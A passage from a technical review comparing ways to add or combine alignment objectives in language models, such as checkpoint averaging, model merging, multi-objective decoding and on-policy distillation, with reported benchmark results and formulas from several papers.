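Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, average past checkpoints for a different purpose. In iterative DPO, the latest policy writes new responses, a judge turns them into preference pairs, and that policy becomes the reference model for the next round. If some labels are wrong, the policy learns the errors and the next round starts from a distorted reference. TPMM-DPO (trajectory-aware preference-guided model merging) uses a weighted average of all the policies so far as the reference:

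$$\theta^* = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \alpha_t\, \theta^{(t)}, \qquad \alpha = \mathrm{softmax}(w)$$

The softmax turns any set of numbers $w$ into positive weights that sum to one. With two checkpoints, this is the partial return with $\omega = \alpha_1$. To choose the weights, TPMM-DPO freezes the checkpoints and adjusts only $w$ to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\theta^*}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta^*}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right] + \lambda \sum_{t} \alpha_t \log \alpha_t$$

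The first term gives more weight to checkpoints that help the merged model prefer the better response in each pair. The second spreads the weights across checkpoints, because without it they tended to collapse onto one. The developer has to store every past policy. The merged model is only a reference, and the final product is the policy from the last round.

Fu and Xue trained Llama 3.2-3B for three rounds on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. After each round, they formed pairs from new responses scored by the reward model UltraRM-13B, then swapped the labels of a random 10% of the pairs. The table shows each model's win rate against the model before preference training, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano. The second column of results uses prompts from UltraFeedback, which was not used in training.

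| Method | Helpfulness win rate | UltraFeedback win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO, rounds 1 → 2 → 3 | 56.8% → 61.5% → 59.7% | 54.2% → 57.4% → 51.1% |
| sDPO, which divides the data into successive rounds | 61.8% | 55.3% |
| rDPO, which corrects the loss for wrong labels | 65.9% | 57.9% |
| Equal average as reference, rounds 2 → 3 | 62.4% → 63.7% | 57.0% → 57.2% |
| TPMM-DPO, rounds 2 → 3 | 62.9% → 68.4% | 57.6% → 58.7% |

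The merged reference prevented the decline in the third round, and learned weights worked better than equal ones. TPMM-DPO's lead over rDPO was smaller, at 2.5 points on helpfulness and 0.8 on UltraFeedback. It also had the highest UltraRM score, but this is weaker evidence because the same reward model had labelled the training pairs. The helpfulness win rate varied with the strength of the spreading term, from 63.0% with $\lambda = 0$ to 68.4% with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 64.8% with $\lambda = 0.5$, where the weights were nearly equal.

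Accumulated label noise doesn't fully explain the benefit. With no swapped labels, iterative DPO kept improving and reached 63.9% in the third round, but TPMM-DPO reached 70.8%. TPMM-DPO's lead over iterative DPO was 8.7 points with 10% of labels swapped, 5.7 with 30% and only 1.1 with 50%, where the labels carry no information. At 50% and above, TPMM-DPO got worse between the second and third rounds.

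All three rounds train for helpfulness, so the experiment repeats one objective and never adds another. The idealised RLHF solution suggests that the method could even weaken an older one. Averaging the weights of nearby models roughly averages their log-probabilities, so a reference that gives the first-round policy a share of $\alpha_1$ and the starting model the rest is roughly proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{\alpha_1 r_1/\beta}$. The second round then leads to

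$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_0\, e^{(\alpha_1 r_1 + r_2)/\beta}$$

Ordinary iterative DPO would count $r_1$ in full. The smaller total from averaging helps to prevent over-optimisation if both rounds use the same reward, but if $r_2$ is a new objective, the old one loses influence. The learned weights could correct this only if the pairs used to choose them included some for the old objective.

### Averaging checkpoints within one run

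A developer can also average checkpoints from a single training run. Yu and Choi (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging*, did this with LoRA adapters, giving more weight to checkpoints with a lower training loss. If $\ell_i$ is the loss of checkpoint $i$ and $k_i$ its rank, with 0 for the lowest loss, its weight is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\ell_i}\; p^{\,q^{k_i}}, \qquad p < 1,\; q > 1$$

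The second factor is there because losses late in training are nearly equal. For losses of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, weighting by $1/\ell_i$ alone gives shares of 34%, 33% and 33%. With $p = 0.7$ and $q = 1.5$, the shares become 41%, 34% and 25%. Yu and Choi also tried weighting checkpoints by the number of training steps, but this worked less well.

They trained Gemma-2b-it on HH-RLHF with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, and evaluated it on tests of toxicity and truthfulness. The best merge scored 0.4920, about 1% higher than the final checkpoint (0.4863) and the newest checkpoint in the merge (0.4872). A plain average of the same checkpoints achieved about half the improvement, scoring 0.4891. All of the gain came from truthfulness, since the toxicity score fell slightly. They chose the best merge by trying many on these same benchmarks, which tends to exaggerate small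 gains. In a mathematics experiment, the best merge beat the final checkpoint by 1.76% and the newest merged checkpoint by 5.05%.

Every checkpoint in such an average was trained on the same objective. Yu and Choi list the restriction to a single run and a single task as a limitation.

### Whether an earlier reward would survive

Together, these experiments support averaging as a way to recover general abilities and to stabilize repeated training on one objective. They do not establish that averaging preserves an earlier reward objective when a model learns a new one, because none of the four papers trains a model on one reward, adds a second, averages the new weights with the earlier ones and then measures the first reward again.

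The choice of predecessor also matters more when there is an earlier reward to protect. Lin and colleagues return towards the model before preference training. After two rounds with different rewards, returning to that model would give

$$\theta_0 + \omega\,(\tau_{\mathrm{old}} + \delta)$$

which shrinks the old objective's weight change along with the new one's. The developer would have to return towards the aligned model from just before the new round. That in turn restores some of the behaviour the new round was meant to remove. If the older model encouraged emotional reliance, a return with $\omega = 0.5$ might bring some of that encouragement back.

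Bhandari and colleagues' measurements give some reason to expect a modest benefit. On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by about half a point, with or without earlier helpfulness training. If helpfulness training had brought the margin to a peak, harmlessness training should have lowered it less from there than from the starting model. The similar drops suggest that the margin falls roughly linearly. In that case, averaging the two models equally would raise it from 0.228 to about 0.48 and give up about half of the harmlessness gain. If the margin had been at a peak and fallen quadratically, it would recover to about 0.61. Averaging the checkpoints from both stages at a few values of $\omega$ and repeating the tests would show which estimate is closer, with no new training.

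## Merging, continued training and retraining compared

A developer choosing between the three routes needs to see them tested on the same model with the same data. Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest such test in *Merge to Learn*, although they taught new skills from example answers rather than rewards. They added three skills to a model that could already follow instructions: understanding scientific papers, refusing dangerous requests, and coding.

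The general model was Llama 2 7B, trained on 275,464 examples from Tülu 2, a public collection of instructions and answers. The researchers had removed many of the collection's science, coding and refusal examples to leave room for improvement. The new data consisted of 61,349 science examples, 66,161 dangerous prompts paired with refusals, and 156,526 coding examples.

Continued training used only the new examples, while retraining started from the pre-trained model $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and used both old and new examples. For merging, the researchers trained $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ on only the new examples, multiplied the resulting task vector by a coefficient $\omega$, and added the scaled vector to the general model.

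The researchers made five versions with each method, varying the amount of new data for continued training and retraining, and $\omega$ for merging. The table shows the versions that scored best on science validation questions. The general score averages five tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, truthfulness and open-ended answers.

| Method | General | Science | Steps for all runs | Steps for one run on all the data |
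|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding science | 49.9 | 27.9 | – | – |
| Continued training | 33.7 | 40.6 | 1,005 | 479 |
| Retraining | 50.6 | 37.8 | 11,766 | 2,631 |
| Merging | 47.1 | 38.2 | 479 | 479 |

Continued training raised the science score the most but lowered the model's general score by a third. Most of that drop came from AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, where the score fell from 74.2 to 17.0. The reasoning score barely changed (44.8 before, 45.1 after), so the training may mainly have changed how the model answers, though the mathematics score also fell, from 32.5 to 22.0. Merging matched retraining on science and came within four points of it on the general tests.

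Morrison and colleagues put the training needed for merging at about 4% of that for retraining, but this compares one run for merging with five for retraining. A single retraining run on all the data takes about 2,631 steps at their batch size of 128, and merging takes about 18% as many. (These counts assume one pass over the data. The researchers made two, which doubles the step counts but doesn't change the ratios.) The saving is still large, and it is larger for a developer who doesn't know the right proportion of new data, because trying another $\omega$ takes no training. Merging saves no training per run compared with continued training, since both methods train on the same new examples.

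The researchers also picked versions for the best balance between general and new skills. Among these, merging preserved the general score but improved the new skills less than retraining did. Science scores rose by 26% with merging and 39% with retraining, and coding scores by 33% and 51%.

### Three skills at once

The results were more mixed when all three skills were combined in one model. The safety score averages three tests of harmful or toxic output. The last column shows how often the model answered safe prompts that look dangerous.

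| Method | General | Science | Coding | Safety | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding skills | 49.9 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 50.3 | 99.2% |
| Continued training | 40.3 | 37.9 | 58.2 | 99.8 | 16.0% |
| Retraining | 50.1 | 39.2 | 57.9 | 95.0 | 37.2% |
| Merging | 51.1 | 26.6 | 45.3 | 84.0 | 93.2% |

The merged model refused needlessly far less often than the other two, which is the strongest result in its favour. It was also less safe, so part of the difference may come from weaker safety training. The researchers set each $\omega$ to the size of the new dataset divided by the size of the general one, which gave the safety vector a strength of only 0.24. The safety data also contained only refusals. Adding safe prompts with proper answers might have helped the retrained model a good deal, but the researchers did not test this.

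The paper lists no additional training steps for the merged model, assuming that the three specialists already exist. Training them takes 2,219 steps, as many as continued training on the same data and about half as many as one retraining run.

The science score ended up below its starting level. To find out why, Morrison and colleagues merged the vectors in pairs. The safety vector alone lowered the science score from 27.8 to 25.6, and the coding vector alone lowered it to 24.9. If these losses added up, the two vectors together would give a score of 22.7, but the measured score was 18.8. Adding the science vector to that pair raised the score to 26.6. This 7.8-point gain was slightly larger than the 7.0 points the science vector added on its own, so the merge preserved the benefit of the science training, and the damage came from the other two vectors interfering with each other. TIES and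 DARE, two merging methods designed to reduce interference, gave science scores of 28.0 and 24.7.

This is awkward for a developer who adds objectives one at a time. Each new vector can pass its tests when merged alone but still harm a skill, even a third one, when combined with another vector. The average score can also hide the harm. In the three-skill merge, the score on BioRED, a science task, rose from 33.2 to 49.3, while one of the two scores on QASPER, another task, fell from 23.7 to 9.2.

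Morrison and colleagues also tried a soup-style interpolation and WiSE-FT, which moves the weights partway back towards those of a predecessor. Both could reach high scores on the new skill but lost much more general performance than adding a task vector did. This is surprising for WiSE-FT, because it leaves the old weight change at full strength. The researchers suspect that the science data were too unlike the general data. When they mixed an equal amount of general data into the continued training before applying WiSE-FT, the new model did better on both science and general tasks. A specialist trained from $\theta_{\mathrm{pre}}$ has no general instruction-following to unlearn, so its task vector may contain less that undoes the old training.

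None of these models had preference training or reinforcement learning, a limitation that Morrison and colleagues acknowledge. Continued training may therefore have caused larger losses than a developer would see when training with rewards, since Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training.

### Mixing preference data or merging preference-trained models

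Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, study the problem of combining alignment objectives more directly. They used DPO on ten preference datasets covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, starting from instruction-following Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B models. For merging, they trained five specialist models, each on the datasets labelled for one criterion or a pair of criteria. For joint training, they mixed the datasets in three ways. They used a fixed ratio, selected preference pairs with a reward model, or filtered out pairs that conflict between objectives with a method called Hummer.

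They compared these mixtures with twelve existing merging methods and one of their own. The strongest existing method, TSVM, works layer by layer. It splits each specialist's weight change into separate directions by singular value decomposition, keeps the strongest ones, adjusts them so that the specialists' directions lie at right angles to each other, and adds the results. The researchers' own method, RESM, changes the strength of each specialist's contribution:

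$$\theta_l = \theta_l^0 + \sum_i U_i\,(\alpha_i S_i)\,V_i^{\top}$$

$\theta_l^0$ is the starting weights of layer $l$, $S_i$ contains the strengths of specialist $i$'s directions, and $U_i$ and $V_i$ contain the adjusted directions. The factor $\alpha_i$ is the specialist's share of all unusually large weight changes in the layer. If these changes add up to 3 for one of two specialists and 1 for the other, the factors are 0.75 and 0.25.

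The first four columns of scores in the table are for Llama 3, and higher is better throughout. SaladBench tests safety, and OR-Bench tests whether a model refuses harmless prompts. The overall gain is the average of the percentage improvements in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | SaladBench | OR-Bench | Overall gain, Llama 3 | Overall gain, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
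| Starting model | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – | – |
| Data mixed by fixed ratio | 59.7 | 54.7 | 92.1 | 35.4 | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| Data filtered by Hummer | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% | 1.5% |
| Rewarded soup | 59.9 | 57.6 | 90.9 | 50.1 | 9.6% | −0.2% |
| TSVM | 59.3 | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% | 3.4% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that merging does as well as data mixing or better. That holds for the best merging methods, but the plain rewarded soup, as reported, trailed the best mixture on both models. The Llama 3 results are closer than they appear in the table, because Hummer's printed averages are higher than those calculated from its individual scores. Recalculating lowers Hummer's overall gain to about 8.8%, just below the soup's.

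Most of the merging methods' advantage on Llama 3 comes from OR-Bench. Higher harmlessness scores account for more than three-quarters of RESM's overall gain, yet RESM scored lower than the starting model on SaladBench. Merging made the model refuse fewer harmless prompts but did not make it safer. Hummer scored higher than RESM on SaladBench and helpfulness, which the researchers acknowledge as an exception. On Mistral, Hummer also scored higher than RESM on honesty (62.1 against 61.5), though neither improved on the starting model.

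The helpfulness score is a poor measure of chat ability. It averages eight tests, seven of which cover mathematics, knowledge and coding. The only conversational test, MT-Bench, is scored from 1 to 10, while the others are scored up to 100. A full-point improvement on MT-Bench would raise the average by only 0.125.

There is also some doubt about why RESM works. An appendix to the paper describes $\alpha_i$ as reducing the influence of specialists with many large changes, but the formula increases it. A second part of the method keeps more directions in layers where most weight changes are small, and counts any change below 0.1 as small. At the learning rates used, a weight would need about 200,000 training steps to change by 0.1, so nearly every change should count as small and the rule should treat all layers alike. The scores may still be sound, but they are better evidence that the method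 as a whole works than that the explanation of it is correct.

### Preference training in stages

Yang and colleagues also ran a sequential test, which bears more directly on the claim that soups prevent forgetting. They trained a model with DPO first for helpfulness and honesty, then for helpfulness and harmlessness, and finally for helpfulness alone. They compared this model with merges of specialists that all started from the original instruction-following model.

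| Model | Honesty, Llama 3 | OR-Bench, Llama 3 | Honesty, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.5 | 27.0 | 62.2 |
| After stage 1 (helpfulness and honesty) | 56.0 | 39.8 | 61.3 |
| After stage 2 (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 52.2 | 78.0 | 56.4 |
| After stage 3 (helpfulness) | 53.2 | 71.6 | 57.4 |
| Rewarded soup | 54.2 | 62.8 | 58.6 |
| RESM | 54.5 | 75.3 | 59.2 |

On Llama 3, the first stage of sequential training raised honesty by 2.5 points, and the next two stages removed the whole gain. Merging kept part of it, 0.7 points with the soup and 1.0 with RESM. On Mistral, every method lowered honesty, but the merges lowered it less than sequential training did.

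The differences are too small to show which method is better. The honesty test has 500 prompts, so each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of prompts alone. A one-point gap between the soup and the sequentially trained model could easily be due to chance.

On OR-Bench, however, the soup finished almost nine points behind sequential training, probably because each specialist contributed only part of its weight change. Sequential training could also build on earlier progress. In the main experiment, training on the stage 2 data raised the starting model's score from 27.0 to 58.9, but raised the stage 1 model's score from 39.8 to 78.0. Specialists that are trained separately and then merged have no chance of such transfer during training.

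The models being merged may also have been trained with different methods, for example if a developer changes algorithms between releases. In *Is heterogeneous model soup tasty?*, Motyka, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-billion-parameter Polish model with DPO and two related methods, KTO and ORPO, then averaged the resulting models' weights in equal shares. Over three runs per combination, safety stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the average of the two source models. Proactivity fell 22 points below that average when DPO and KTO models were combined, and 20 points below it for DPO and ORPO. Linear mode connectivity therefore nearly held for safety but failed for proactivity. All the models were trained on the same preference data, so the study tests combinations of algorithms, not objectives, and small differences are uncertain because it used only 181 prompts.

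### Specialists trained by reinforcement learning

*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), which describes a company's model for internal use, provides the closest comparison for developers who use RL. The company trained one GRPO specialist for each of three rewards, two of which a program can check, and merged the specialists. It compared this with joint GRPO on all three rewards, at 8 and 32 billion parameters. It chose merging because joint training depended on a fragile balance between domains, which it would have to find again whenever it added a capability.

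The order of merging mattered. The developers merged two models at a time by spherical interpolation, and got the best results by combining the two specialists with checkable rewards first and then adding the general one. The advantage over other orders was larger than the variation they measured between checkpoints of a specialist. Order does not matter in ordinary averaging, because any sequence of weighted averages is equivalent to one weighted average. The comparison supports merging as a practical way to add rewards, but all three specialists belonged to one planned release, so it does not show what happens to an old reward after a series of later additions.

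Other work suggests that specialists merge better if their training already includes several objectives. *Merge and Guide* (2025) describes Bone Soup, which trains each model on a blend of rewards. Suppose one model trains on 80% completeness and 20% factuality, and another on the reverse. Merging them in equal shares then corresponds to valuing both objectives equally. The developer can aim for completeness alone by extrapolating, which means taking 4/3 of the first model and subtracting 1/3 of the second. In the paper's experiments, extrapolated models outperformed a rewarded soup's single-reward specialists. PPO training was also more stable on blended rewards.

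*Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit for supervised training. Merging single-objective specialists often led to sharp trade-offs, while specialists trained on mixtures that leaned towards one objective combined better. The paper attributes the difference to specialists drifting apart in weight space when they train on unrelated data.

Blending makes it harder to add objectives later, much as VC-Soup's data filter does. Training a new specialist requires the old reward models or data again, and the old specialists would need retraining to include the new objective.

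### Command A: merging, then more alignment

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) shows how a commercial developer combined the routes in a 111-billion-parameter model. The company alternated between training one model and training several in parallel:

1. Train the base model to follow instructions.
2. From that checkpoint, train six specialists on example answers, for code, safety, answering from retrieved documents, mathematics, multilingual use, and general long-context work.
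3. Average the six into one model.
4. From the average, train six new specialists with preference pairs or rewards, choosing the method that suits each domain.
5. Average these as well.
6. Train the result further on human preferences.

Cohere chose the averaging weights by hand and by systematic search. Giving a specialist model a larger share usually improved its own domain, but the losses in other domains were much harder to predict. More complex methods, including task vectors and spherical interpolation, did not significantly improve the results. Averaging took little compute compared with testing each candidate, since the company used 500 separate measurements to develop the final model.

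Cohere's team built merges that left out one specialist at a time to find which ones damaged the others. Even small differences in formatting between specialists' data could cause this damage. The team addressed it by including a little data from other domains in every specialist's training, as the work on blended objectives would suggest. Using the strongest mathematics models sometimes made the merged model worse. Cohere concludes that consistency between specialists matters more than the peak performance of each.

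Some specialists lost abilities during their own training, particularly in handling long documents, because that training used shorter texts. Before the specialists were combined, averaging a specialist's weights with those of the model it came from recovered much of the lost ability while keeping the new one.

The safety specialist needed different training from the others. The team separated examples that teach refusal from examples that teach helpfulness so that it could balance them. It also included harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, which the safety data in *Merge to Learn* lacked. The specialist learned refusal from example answers and helpfulness from preference pairs, with equal weight on the two losses.

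The last step, which Cohere calls polishing, repaired faults left by merging and aligned the whole model with human preferences. It began with supervised training on the best of four generated answers to each prompt, as ranked by a reward model. The team then alternated between training on fixed preference pairs and online RLHF until human ratings stopped improving. Alternating helped avoid regressions and limit exploitation of the reward model. To protect the model's existing skills, the team included mathematics, coding and instruction-following examples in the preference data. During RLHF, they also added a penalty on weight changes and a supervised loss on high-quality earlier data.

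According to Cohere, this stage did more than any other to make the model respond safely and helpfully. The company therefore did not rely on averaging to preserve alignment. It merged specialists to combine their abilities and then used sequential refinement, with safeguards, for the behaviour that affects every reply. Cohere did not publish a version trained jointly or sequentially throughout, so the result shows that the combination can work at this scale, without showing that it works better than the alternatives. (Other developers use distillation in place of joint training or merging.)

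The order of the stages also determines how much work it would take to add a criterion later. Adding one at the second merge requires training one new specialist, searching again for averaging weights and doing another round of polishing. Adding one at the first merge changes the averaged model, which is the starting point for all six later specialists. The developer would then have to retrain those six or accept that the specialists no longer share a starting point.

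## Combining outputs and distilling earlier checkpoints

If specialists no longer share a starting point, averaging their weights can produce a broken model, but a developer can still combine their predictions. The simplest way is to run every specialist for each reply. The developer can also use the specialists as teachers for a single student model, which takes one more training run but leaves only one model to serve.

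### Mixing predictions token by token

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, propose multi-objective decoding (MOD). As for a rewarded soup, the developer trains one specialist $\pi_i$ per reward, with $\pi_0$ as the reference model. For each new token of a reply, every specialist gives a probability to each candidate $s$, and MOD picks the candidate with the highest weighted product:

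$$y_t = \arg\max_{s}\; \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(s \mid x, y_{<t})^{\,w_i}, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Suppose a helpful and a harmless model have equal weights and there are three candidates.

| Candidate | Helpful model | Harmless model | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.17 |

MOD selects B, which neither model rates as most probable. A plain average of the two probabilities would select A, to which the harmless model gives a probability near zero.

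The product comes from the exact solution of the RLHF problem. If each specialist has reached its optimum, $\pi_i$ is proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{r_i/\beta}$, and because the weights sum to one,

$$\prod_i \pi_i^{\,w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_0 \exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i\Big)$$

This is the policy that joint training on the scalarised reward would reach. In the ideal case, MOD can therefore replace joint retraining, and a developer can change the weights between replies. Shi and colleagues extend the argument to several penalties other than the KL divergence.

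MOD also shares a drawback of joint training, since giving weight to a new objective reduces the weight on the old ones. In principle, combining the models as $\pi_0 \prod_i (\pi_i/\pi_0)$ would avoid this. The product is proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{\sum_i r_i/\beta}$, so every reward counts in full, as in ideal sequential refinement. This requires running $\pi_0$ as well as the specialists. Shi and colleagues keep the weights summing to one, so their experiments do not test this combination.

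MOD's optimality proof applies to whole responses. Among all responses with at least a certain weighted reward, the one with the highest weighted product is the most probable under $\pi_0$. Searching all responses is infeasible, so MOD chooses one token at a time and can miss the best response. Suppose two equally weighted models both start with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A, one model continues with C 98% of the time and the other with D 98% of the time. After B, both always continue with E. The best response starting with A has a product of $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.98 \times 0.02} = 0.084$, while BE has a product of 0.4. MOD still starts with A because it looks only one token ahead.

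Real specialists also fall short of their optimum. Shi and colleagues prove that if every specialist's log-probabilities are within $L$ of the ideal ones, and every specialist, real or ideal, is within a divergence of $C$ from the reference model, the mixture falls short of the optimum by at most $2e^{C}L$. They treat $C$ as a small constant, which may be right for a short answer, but $C$ applies to the whole response and so tends to grow with length. At $C = 0.1$ the bound is about $2.2L$, while at $C = 20$ it is about a billion times $L$, which is too loose to be useful to a developer.

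### The argument against averaging weights

MOD and a rewarded soup use the same specialists, so Shi and colleagues can compare them directly. They prove that for some networks and rewards under a KL penalty, no average of the specialists' weights gives the best policy. Soups are therefore not always Pareto-optimal, though the proof doesn't show how often they fail. Even when some average is optimal, its coefficients may differ considerably from the reward weights, so setting $\lambda_i = w_i$ can give a poor result.

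The two methods coincide when the specialists differ only in a final linear layer, because averaging that layer's weights also averages the scores from which the model computes its probabilities, as MOD does. Changes to earlier layers break the equivalence. Shi and colleagues give the example of an attention layer, where reversing the signs of both the query and key matrices leaves the output unchanged, but averaging the reversed layer with the original sets both matrices to zero. This problem, like that of the swapped hidden units, mainly affects models that don't share a starting checkpoint.

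In experiments with Llama 2 7B specialists trained by PPO, MOD beat the soup on every pair of objectives from helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With all three weighted equally, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than the soup's. Joint training balanced harmlessness and humour better than MOD did. In a separate safety test with DPO models, a retraining method did slightly better than MOD.

MOD can also combine models of different sizes, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one trained for safety and the other on general feedback. Lower numbers are better in the last column.

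| Model or mixture | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.7 | 5.0 |
| Safety model | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| General model | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| Equal mixture | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| 75% coding, 10% safety, 15% general | 53.0 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 0.6 |

The last mixture beat the coding model on all four measures, but the equal mixture was worse at coding than any of the three models in it. Leaving every old specialist unchanged therefore doesn't guarantee that the combination keeps their abilities, and a developer has to test mixtures of outputs as carefully as mixtures of weights.

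To add an objective, the developer trains one more specialist and chooses new weights for combining the specialists' outputs. The existing specialists don't change, so setting the new one's weight to zero restores the old system. But a system with five objectives has to run five models for every token it produces. If the specialists are LoRA adapters on one frozen base model, they need much less memory but still require five forward passes per token.

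### Correctors and routers

A separate corrector model can keep the extra work the same however many objectives there are. In *MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the aligned model writes a reply and the corrector rewrites it to improve on objectives listed in its prompt. The corrector trains on pairs of responses, learning to turn the one that is worse on the named objectives into the better one. It doesn't need the aligned model's weights, so it also works with closed models such as GPT-3.5-Turbo. The developer adds an objective by describing it in the prompt, and the paper reports improvements on six objectives that the corrector had not trained on. As with conditioned models, a short description may not be enough for a criterion that needs a detailed guide. The aligned model loses nothing it has learned, since its weights don't change, but the corrector can still make a good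 reply worse.

*Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps the specialists but runs them inside a single model. Its method, HoE, compresses each specialist's weight change into a LoRA adapter and freezes it. Small routers in each layer then set how strongly each adapter is applied at each token. HoE reached better trade-offs than both MOD and rewarded soups, although a method that conditions on rewards in the prompt did slightly better at some weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. Li and colleagues attribute that method's advantage to online training, which handles strong conflicts better.

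To add an objective to HoE, the developer adds an adapter and another entry to the list of user preferences, without changing the existing adapters. But the routers require reinforcement learning. A router trained before the new adapter existed has not learned when to use it, so the developer would probably want to train new routers for mixtures that include it.

### Turning several models into one

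On-policy distillation shifts the computation for combining models from inference to training. The student model generates a response, and a fixed teacher model computes the probability it would have given each token. Training then moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student is trained on text it generated itself, the kind of data that limited forgetting in the comparisons of reinforcement learning with supervised training.

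Several teachers can also score the same response. If the student minimises a weighted sum of its divergences from them, then

$$\sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_i\big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\pi_\theta \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{1}{Z}\textstyle\prod_i \pi_i^{\,w_i}\Big] - \log Z$$

where $Z$ makes the product a probability distribution. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the student, the best student is the mixture that MOD aims for, but in one model.

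The developers discussed below usually give each prompt a single teacher instead. A mathematics prompt goes to the checkpoint that was best at mathematics, and a conversation goes to one trained on human preferences, so no objective loses weight to another on its own prompts. Distilling from the old model also reduces the divergence on old prompts, which Luo and colleagues' limit on forgetting depends on. The limit holds whichever of the two models generates the responses.

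Prompts that involve several objectives are harder to handle. If a user who is attached to the model asks for medical advice, a teacher trained before the emotional reliance criterion was introduced will reward the old style of reply. The developer has to send such prompts to the newer teacher and, as with a replay buffer, remove any that a new rule has made outdated.

### One token in GLM-5

GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI (Z.ai), went through three stages of reinforcement learning after supervised training. The first taught reasoning, the second taught tasks that use tools, and the third rewarded factual correctness, empathy and the quality of particular kinds of text. According to *GLM-5* (2026), training for these objectives in sequence can gradually degrade earlier abilities, so the developers added on-policy distillation as a last stage. The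 final checkpoints of earlier stages serve as teachers, and the prompts come from those teachers' training data.

The loss is the one GLM-5 uses for reinforcement learning, with a different training signal $\hat A_t$. For a single response $y$ it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{pop}(\rho_t)\, \min\!\Big(r_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon_{\mathrm{low}},\, 1+\epsilon_{\mathrm{high}})\,\hat A_t\Big)\right]$$

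$$\hat A_t = \mathrm{sg}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ makes training treat the gap as a constant. The ratio $r_t$ compares the token's current probability with its probability when the student generated it, and clipping limits how far one batch can change this ratio. The ratio $\rho_t$ corrects for small differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model. The function $\mathrm{pop}$ leaves $\rho_t$ unchanged within a set range (0.5 to 2 in the reasoning stage) and replaces it with zero outside that range, so that training ignores the token.

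Suppose the student is partway through a mathematics problem, and its next word will be "Check" with probability 0.2 or "So" with probability 0.8. The reasoning teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. This time the student writes "Check".

1. The teacher's software returns 0.6, so $\hat A_t = \log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10$.
2. Nothing has changed since the student wrote the word, so $r_t = 1$. If the two pieces of software agree, $\rho_t = 1$ as well.
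3. The gap is positive, so the update makes "Check" more probable at this point.

If the student had written "So", the gap would have been $\log(0.4/0.8) = -0.69$, and the update would have made "So" less probable. As the student's probabilities approach the teacher's, both gaps shrink to zero and the training signal fades. Each gap measures only one token, so the signal doesn't capture how that token affects the rest of the response.

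GRPO gives every token in a response the same signal, and GLM-5's reasoning stage sampled 32 responses per prompt to compute it. Distillation gives each token its own signal and needs only one response per prompt, because it compares the model with a teacher rather than comparing responses with each other. The developer has to keep the old checkpoints and their prompts but not the old reward models.

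### Ordering and distillation at NVIDIA

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a sequence of reinforcement learning stages that they ordered to limit interference. Training the model to follow strict instructions tended to weaken its performance on human preferences, while preference training hardly affected instruction following. They therefore trained instruction following first and human preferences later.

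The second stage combined science questions, tool use and structured output because training on them together didn't lower any of the scores the company tracked. Long-document training had its own stage because including other kinds of task made the model worse on unrelated tests. The team also added a small KL penalty during preference training to protect other abilities, but used none in most other stages.

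Careful ordering did not remove the problem. Some training with automatically checked rewards made the model's reasoning shorter and could make it worse at mathematics. Preference training, despite its small average effect, sometimes reduced instruction following. NVIDIA placed a distillation stage after the second round of reinforcement learning to restore the balance, with three teachers:

- For mathematics, the checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning.
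- For human preferences, a specialist trained with RLHF from that same early checkpoint.
- For the other tasks, a checkpoint from the first two reinforcement learning stages.

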